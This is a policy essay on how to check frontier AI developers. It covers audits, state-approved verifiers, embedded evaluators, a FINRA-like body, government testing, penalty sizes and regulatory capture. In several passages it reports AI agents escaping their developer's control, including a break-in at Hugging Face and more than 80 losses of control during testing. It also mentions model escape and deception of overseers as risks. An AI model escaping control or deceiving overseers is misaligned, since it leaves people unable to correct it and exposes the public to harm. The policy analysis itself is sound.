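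On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis then estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, the FAA among the last.

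*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published in September 2020 by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee, includes several findings about people who were supposed to represent the FAA inside Boeing. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within four seconds. Some of these representatives knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. Boeing employees also discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system to attract less scrutiny, and one of the representatives agreed.

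In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots of disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It kept delivering the planes and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House report also describes other safety disputes in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers and sided with Boeing. More government engineers would not have helped in those cases.

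The MAX returned to service after about 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and pilots must now train in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit, lets those members speak directly to the agency, and forbids managers to interfere with their work. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating decisions about them. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against its members.

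Defenders of delegation reply that nobody understands an aircraft better than the people designing it. The acting head of the FAA told the Senate in 2019 that doing all certification in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation worked and should continue, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under it. Congress reformed the system but didn't abolish it.

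The argument about expertise is at least as strong for AI, where developers pay salaries that governments can't match. Boeing had the expertise, and its own pilot found the danger six years before the first crash. But the knowledge stayed inside the company because the people who had it worked for managers who would have to explain any delay. A drafter who lets developers' staff do some of the checking can borrow from the 2020 law by having a public authority approve those staff, letting them go to it directly, and barring the company from punishing them for doing so. The authority also needs enough experts of its own to know what to ask.

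### Five arrangements for AI

American legislators and AI companies have proposed or adopted several ways of checking developers, which differ in how much power they leave to the company being checked.

| | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can dismiss the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditors | The developer | The developer | The developer in full, the state and the public after redactions | The developer, by hiring another firm next year |
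| California verifiers | The developer, from a list approved by the state, if it wants one | Usually the developer | The developer, and others if it chooses | The developer can change verifier, and the state can remove one from the list |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Donors, in METR's case | The evaluator and the developer, and the public if their agreement allows | The developer |
| A body like FINRA | The body itself | The industry, through compulsory fees | The body and the agency above it | The body, under the agency's supervision |
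| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | The government and usually the developer | The government |

### Auditors hired by the developer

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

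Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor has a right to see unredacted material, but the developer can insist that it read the material on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety.

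The ban on paying for results prevents the crudest form of the Gujarat problem. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, and nobody rechecks a sample of its work. Officials who suspect that an auditor has missed something will also have trouble proving it from a redacted report. It is reasonable to keep a full account of a developer's defences from the public, because it would help thieves, but that doesn't justify withholding it from the state. The bill exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so officials could hold them without having to release them.

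The audit also covers less than its name suggests. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its legal duties. Those duties are mainly to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

Illinois could fix much of this without replacing the system. The Senate's version lets the state charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. If the state collected the audit fees in the same way, it could assign the auditors itself, pay them enough to do the work and send a second team to repeat part of it. The cost would be trivial for a company with Anthropic's revenue. The shortage of competent auditors would be a bigger obstacle, and the state would have to make sure the few who qualify aren't hoping for other work from the same developers.

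### Verifiers approved by the state

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, gives the state a say in who may call itself an independent verification organisation. The Government Operations Agency must set criteria for these bodies by January 2028, along with procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) allows a verifier to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

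Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Under an early version of SB 813, private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, according to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model then hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

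The change makes California less likely to repeat the mistake with credit ratings. Under the early version, a certificate would have been valuable to a developer even if everyone knew the certifier was lenient. Now a court can ask how good the audit was. But developers also have less reason to pay for an audit, particularly if it might turn up something a victim's lawyer could use.

California can remove a bad verifier, which Illinois cannot, but it may find that power hard to use. Verifiers have to send the state a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at each developer. The law doesn't provide for repeat checks. An official could therefore learn that a verifier's funding had changed and still not know that the verifier had passed an unsafe model. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an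 earlier draft would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards for audits. Under the final text, the agency instead identifies criteria for the verifiers, which leaves them more freedom to decide what counts as a good result.

### Evaluators with desks in the building

In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", as quoted in a Townhall column. They could watch a model in training and see near misses that never reach a yearly report. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR's investigators were able to describe what OpenAI's agents had done and why, which an auditor could not have worked out from a published framework.

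Amodei named METR as the kind of organisation he had in mind. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former adviser on AI, objected: "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." He saw the plan as an attempt by leading developers to control their own regulation.

METR says that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. This answers part of the objection, but people who share friends, former employers and donors with a company may judge it kindly without being paid to. Duflo and colleagues mention psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when the rules changed. But those auditors visited for a day at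 a time and did not share an office with the people they were checking.

METR's report on OpenAI was unflattering, which is some evidence against bias, but it doesn't show how METR would treat Anthropic, the company Sacks was talking about. Someone drafting a law doesn't have to settle whether METR is biased, because the same doubt would arise about almost any group with the necessary skills. The larger weakness is that the developer invites the evaluators in and can revoke their access. A law could let a public authority choose the evaluators, forbid the developer to remove them, and give them a right to report to the authority without the developer's permission. It could also limit how long they stay, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by normally moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years.

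### A self-regulatory body with an agency above it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that polices American securities brokers. Brokers pay for it, and most have to belong to it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI. A board of independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and the federal government would oversee the body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Trump administration was considering its own version, which would report to the SEC, but hadn't decided what the body would test or how to fund it.

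Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's idea. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

Under this design, unlike in Illinois, a developer can't shop for a lenient examiner. Compulsory fees work like Gujarat's common fund, and the body can pay more than a government department. But all the money still comes from the companies it examines. The body would have only a handful of large members, so each would have far more influence over it than a single broker has over FINRA, which oversees thousands of firms. The experts on its board would also need fixed terms and protection from dismissal, or the industry could replace them for being strict.

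Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and because the SEC approves its rules and supervises its work. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. An AI body would not have nearly a century of law to rely on, because Congress has not yet decided what a frontier developer must do to be safe. If the body both wrote those requirements and checked compliance, the industry would be paying for both. The SEC is also an odd choice to supervise an AI body, since its experience is in protecting investors, not the wider public.

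### Testing by the government

A government can also employ the testers itself. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models, but largely through voluntary agreements with developers. A developer that dislikes the results can't dismiss the testers, though it may be able to stop cooperating. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers to demand access.

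Public testers don't depend on developers for their income, and they can use secret information about weapons or hacking that a private auditor may never see. But they depend on politicians. A government that wants its own companies to win a race with China, or that buys their models for its armed forces, may not welcome a bad result. A government may also be too harsh on a company it dislikes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Anthropic called the measure excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. As Ramzanali and Lenhart note, officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Outsiders had no published test results to help them judge whether the models had been too dangerous in June or had become safe enough by July.

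A law can protect public testers in some of the same ways as private ones. It can give the head of the testing body a fixed term, require the same tests for every developer above the threshold, and make the body publish its conclusions on a set date, with only dangerous details removed. An outside laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests, so a minister who wanted a different result would have to persuade two groups to change their findings.

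## Setting penalties that outweigh the gain

An auditor's honest report of a breach deters nobody unless a penalty is likely to follow. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a gamble that people take when it pays. A penalty deters a breach if

*pF* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities find and punish the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the offender gains. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

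In the two-developer example without liability, a developer gains 20 by rushing. The fine needed to cancel that gain depends on how often the authorities punish a breach.

| Breaches punished | The fine must exceed | Can a developer with 250 to lose pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 400 | No |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | Yes |
| 1 in 5 | 100 | Yes |
| 8 in 10 | 25 | Yes |

Suppose the authorities fine the developer for every breach an auditor reports. If the auditor reports one breach in ten, the fine has to be above 200 to deter the developer from rushing. If it reports eight in ten, a fine above 25 is enough. If the authorities punish only one breach in twenty, a developer with 250 to lose expects to pay at most 12.5, so it rushes however large the official fine is.

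Becker pointed out that raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, while catching more offenders takes inspectors and courts. This favours rare but very large fines, limited by the developer's assets. But penalties also have to rise with the severity of the offence, or they stop deterring worse offences, as George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If the law imposes the maximum fine for reporting an incident a day late, the fine gives a developer that has missed the deadline no reason to report it at all. Becker also noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think the chance of punishment matters more than its size. That may well be true of managers who expect to change jobs before a case ends.

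### What the current laws charge

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The fine applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make certain false statements or break their own safety frameworks. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). Illinois sets the same maximums and also fines developers that skip the required audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever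 is higher.

The American fines are small compared with Anthropic's revenue. Its run rate, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
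| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 24 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 24 |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover | 11 days |

Because a run rate can overstate a year's income, Anthropic's accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are a more reliable measure. They show that the company took in $1 million about every twelve minutes.

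Legislators lowered the maximum penalties in California and New York. California's was $10 million until amendments cut it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so the state will receive fewer reports of near misses. New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the larger is about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

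A fine of $1 million may be enough for a late report, because the developer saves only some staff time. It is far too small for a breach that brings a launch forward. Suppose a developer with a run rate of $65 billion ignores its framework and earns an extra 1 per cent of one month's revenue, or $54 million. Even if the $1 million fine were certain, the developer would be $53 million better off. If the state punished only one such breach in five, the fine would have to exceed $270 million to outweigh the gain. Anthropic could easily pay that, but the cap in the statute rules out a fine that large.

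The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, grows with the company but may also be too low. In the two-developer example, a developer that rushes alone gains 20 and has revenue of 80, so its fine would be at most 2.4. Using the previous year's turnover also favours a company that is growing fast. If its revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is 1 per cent of what it now earns, or less than four days' income. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would keep adding up, but a developer earning $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day, so it could treat the penalty as a running cost.

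### When a fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small can be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to wait when parents collected their children late. Four weeks into the study, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late pick-ups at those centres rose to almost twice their earlier rate, with no such rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept coming late.

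Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation fits a company better. A developer has to worry about an unknown response until a law sets a maximum penalty. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the developer's lawyers know how bad the response can get.

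The study included only six centres that charged the fine, too few to conclude that small charges usually backfire. In 2002 Ireland put a charge of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and *The Most Popular Tax in Europe?* (Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira, 2007) reports that shoppers then used about 90 per cent fewer of them. Irish shoppers could avoid the charge with almost no effort, whereas Haifa parents had to leave work earlier to avoid the fine. A developer that holds back a model for another month of tests is in a position much more like the parents'.

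### When inspections don't lead to penalties

The other warning concerns the chance of punishment. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a test of government inspections in Gujarat, run by the same team as the audit experiment there. Working with the state pollution board, the team roughly doubled inspections at a random half of 960 plants. The inspectors found more violations, but the plants complied only slightly more often and their average emissions barely changed.

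The board already knew fairly well which plants were the extreme polluters, for whom it reserved its harshest penalties. It visited the plants it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. The extra inspections went to plants at random, so they mostly found moderate violations that the board was never going to punish severely. Duflo and her co-authors estimate that an inspection the board chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

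So *p* in Becker's condition is the chance that the authorities find a breach multiplied by the chance that they then punish it. Suppose officials find one breach in five and punish a tenth of those they find. The developer in the example then faces a 2 per cent chance of a fine, so the fine would have to exceed 1,000 to outweigh the gain. Doubling the inspections would lower that figure only to 500, while punishing every breach they find would lower it to 100. The sulphur dioxide programme owed much of its success to a fine that followed almost automatically from a meter reading. An AI law could impose similarly automatic fines for breaches that need little judgement, such as a missed deadline or a missing audit.

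### Penalties other than fines

Halting a model costs a developer far more than the fines in the state laws do. A company with an annual run rate of $65 billion would lose about $5.4 billion in a month without sales. Even if customers used its older models instead and its revenue fell by only a tenth, it would lose $540 million that month. But a halt hurts customers who rely on the model for their work, so officials may hesitate to order one and developers may not believe the threat. Officials can more easily delay a model that nobody uses yet, which makes that threat more credible.

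Anthropic has shown members of Congress its draft bill, which would let the government suspend an AI model in narrow circumstances. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. But because a suspension would depend on danger rather than misconduct, a developer that falsified its test results could keep selling its model unless officials also proved that the model posed such a risk.

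Penalties for executives address a different weakness. Shareholders pay a company's fines, while the manager who approved the early launch may keep his bonus. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties over its diesel software, or roughly $7,300 for each affected car. That is probably far more than the software saved on each car, but the prospect of such penalties did not prevent the fraud. A court also sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had managed the company's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years in prison. The threat of prison may deter a manager who is willing to risk his employer's money.

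If a law punishes executives only for what they knew, they will avoid finding out. American accounting law partly addresses this by making chief executives certify that they have evaluated their company's internal controls, and Jayapal's proposed safety certificates could work the same way. Florida is already trying to hold an AI executive liable under older laws. Its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT names Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

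Governments can also stop buying from a developer. US agencies can exclude a company from federal contracts, normally for up to three years, if its misconduct shows that they can't rely on it. Exclusion affects only developers that want government business, and an agency that depends on one of a few suppliers will be reluctant to exclude that supplier. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a government can use its purchasing against a company that insists on limits to how its AI is used. A law could reduce that danger by allowing exclusion only after a court or another independent body has found a breach.

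### Paying people to report breaches

Employees see breaches that inspectors would miss. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations, and an employee who wins a case under its whistleblower rules can recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, but only the attorney general can seek the law's fines. The amendments that cut the maximum fine also removed this protection for contractors, although people who aren't employees may do some of the testing.

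Protection makes reporting less risky, but it doesn't make it worthwhile for someone whose shares in the company may be worth millions. When someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and concluded that money helps to explain when employees come forward. Copying the SEC's scheme into SB 53 would achieve little while a single fine is capped at $1 million, because the largest reward from one fine would be $300,000.

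In the two-developer example, if staff reports raised the chance of punishment from one in twenty to one in five, the necessary fine would fall from 400 to 100, which a developer with 250 to lose could pay. Rewards for such reports may also attract weak or malicious claims, so the authority needs people who can sort through them.

### American enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that risk level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without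 them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive test of that ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The model's release was public, but the vague wording still made punishment less likely, because the state would first have to prove what the promise meant.

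The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). When the commission confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The commission generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and it can seek a penalty if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion this way in 2019, over a 2012 order.

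California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. Both claims rest on laws older than SB 53, one banning unfair and deceptive business practices and the other letting the state act against a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Suing took some political will, because investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

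The complaint also contains the best available hint of how many incidents go unseen. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If every incident were a breach and an authority punished only the 27 that were disclosed, it would punish about a third of them, and the fine in the two-developer example would have to exceed about 60. But these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, and some may have broken no law.

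The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each entity, the total would be $400,000. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants. The rate was $1,250 per violation, but the company had made a very large number of misleading communications. An AI law that sets a fine per violation should therefore specify how to count violations, which SB 53's penalty clause does not do.

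California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profit from the alleged misconduct. That alone would not be enough to deter a breach, because it only takes back the gain. A developer that gains 20 and has to return it half the time still gains 10 on average. The state's request for a court order could do more, since it might force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If so, an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to keep taking the same risks.

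## Keeping the industry from writing the rule

Legislators in California and New York cut the maximum fines for frontier developers to a tenth of the amounts they had first proposed. Developers gained from the cuts, but this could have happened without the industry capturing the legislatures. Other people also ask for lower fines, and a legislator may simply decide that a fine is too high. To protect a rule from the industry, a drafter has to know how capture works and how to tell it from ordinary disagreement.

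### Why a small industry can beat a large public

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates "primarily for" their benefit. One of his examples was a limit on oil imports, which he said cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 each. Few people would write to Congress over $25, even if they knew they were paying it, but a refinery could gain millions. Consumers would also benefit from a campaign against the limit whether or not they helped pay for it, so most would leave the work to others. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers overcomes this problem more easily than a scattered public.

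Stigler also asked why the oil industry wanted import limits instead of a cash subsidy. He answered that a subsidy would attract new refineries, which would take a share of it. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep out new competitors.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. But states also allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks and where the roads were better, so the railways were not the only influence.

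Political power does not always favour the largest companies either. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest. Conversable Economist (2022) describes a milder version of the theory that the economist Sam Peltzman has since offered. He thinks a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still give large firms an advantage over small ones, as drug approval rules do by making it expensive to get a new drug approved.

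An industry can also influence officials without offering them anything. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where even an official who wants only to serve the public has to rely on companies for information. They also discuss what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that giving it what it wants serves the public.

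### What would count as proof

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. The older such a commission got, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

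They think people diagnose capture too easily. Almost any rule helps somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. To prove capture, they ask for evidence of three things:

- what the public interest was, stated clearly enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

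An industry's motive to influence a rule does not prove that it did so improperly. In 1927, federal regulators refused to open more frequencies to radio stations, and historians often blamed the existing broadcasters, who stood to gain. But Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found no evidence of improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

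Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, the public gets less from a regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new one. They call it corrosive capture when an industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced, and think this is now more common than the use of rules to keep out rivals, which worried Stigler.

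Carpenter and Moss accept that their demanding standard of proof will miss some real cases of capture, because companies rarely write down that they want to harm the public. Someone drafting a rule can't wait for better evidence as a historian can, and can reasonably guard against capture without first proving that it has happened.

### The airline regulator

Under a 1938 law, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. It never let a new company join the trunk airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications and granted none.

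The harm to passengers is fairly clear. The board had no power over airlines that flew within a single state, such as Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas. These airlines charged roughly half as much as the regulated airlines did over similar distances.

It is harder to show that the board had moved away from its purpose. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests reading the public interest from the laws Congress has passed. Under the 1938 law, the board had to encourage air transport and allow competition only as far as sound development required. A board that kept out newcomers to protect existing airlines could claim to be following that law. By Carpenter's standard, Congress itself had made much of the choice to limit competition.

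The airlines' trade association lobbied for the 1938 law, and in 1971 American, TWA and United agreed, with the board's approval, to cut the number of flights on several coast-to-coast routes. But the airlines did not keep all the gains, because they competed for passengers by offering more frequent flights and better meals. Carpenter and Moss consider this the American case that comes closest to full proof of capture, but they call the evidence that the industry caused the shift "elusive".

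The end of the system also counts against Stigler's view that capture is the normal state of regulation, because a scattered public prevailed over a compact industry. Senate hearings in 1975 publicised the difference in fares. In 1977 the economist Alfred Kahn became chairman of the board and began to loosen its controls. Congress voted in 1978 to phase them out, although most of the large airlines had at first opposed the change.

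### The offshore-drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety rules on their rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in American history.

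The best-known evidence against the agency is a pair of reports by the department's inspector general. The first, in 2008, described agency employees who had taken gifts from oil companies and had sex with the companies' staff. But those agency employees sold the government's share of oil and gas and did not inspect rigs. The second, released a month after the explosion, covered an inspection office in Louisiana where staff had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sports events, mostly before 2007. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it, and found no violations.

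The agency's handling of safety plans is better evidence of capture. In 1991 it proposed requiring oil companies to have plans for managing safety. The industry's trade association offered to write a voluntary standard instead, and the agency accepted. In 2009 the agency proposed making parts of such plans compulsory, and BP objected that the voluntary programmes were working well. The agency had not finished the rule when the rig exploded, but issued it within six months. If compulsory plans were in the public interest, the agency's handling of this rule meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture. It doesn't show that the rule would have prevented the explosion.

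Oil companies wanted more drilling. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Christopher Carrigan, who found that voters and elected legislators also pushed the agency to favour the industry and gave it aims that could conflict. Federal law required it to develop the seabed quickly, subject to environmental safeguards. The agency might therefore have favoured production even if its inspectors had not accepted gifts such as football tickets.

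### When large firms ask for rules

Companies sometimes lobby for stricter rules. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that required costly testing and reporting and restricted advertising. Smaller makers opposed it, and critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

An example shows when this pays. Suppose two large firms each sell 40 in a market worth 100, and two small firms each sell 10 and make a profit of 2. A new rule costs every firm the same amount. If the small firms close, the large ones share their customers and keep half of the extra revenue as profit.

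| Cost of the rule to each firm | Small firms | Change in each large firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survive | −1 |
| 3 | Close | +2 |
| 6 | Close | −1 |

The large firms therefore want a rule that costs more than 2 but less than 5. A cheaper rule would cost them money without driving out their rivals, and a more expensive one would cost them more than the rivals' customers are worth.

In *Lobbying for Regulations* (2026), Macedoni and Weinberger looked for this pattern in more than 20,000 American lobbying reports. Companies have to describe what they lobbied about but not which side they took, so Macedoni and Weinberger trained a computer program to work out the companies' positions. They found that a company three-quarters of the way up the ranking by sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one a quarter of the way up with the same amount of capital.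 The difference was greatest in concentrated industries and where most of the cost of compliance did not depend on a company's size.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a draft of the same work, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) found that doubling a company's sales raised its chance of supporting stricter rules by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The program they used for that draft classed about 97 per cent of the reports with a clear position as supportive, compared with 79 per cent of those they had read themselves, so it probably missed much of the opposition. Klement, in *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, reports that the supportive share was about two-thirds in the later version. Companies may also be more willing to put their support for a safety rule in writing than their opposition.

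Macedoni and Weinberger also found that companies with heavy debts and a lot of equipment that was hard to repurpose tended to oppose stricter rules. Frontier developers are large, but they have also committed to enormous purchases of computing. They might therefore accept a rule that requires audits and reports, which cost them little, but resist one that leaves their data centres idle.

### Money in AI politics

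OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. That was nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. These sums are small for the companies; Anthropic took in $7.5 million about every hour and a half in the first nine months of 2026.

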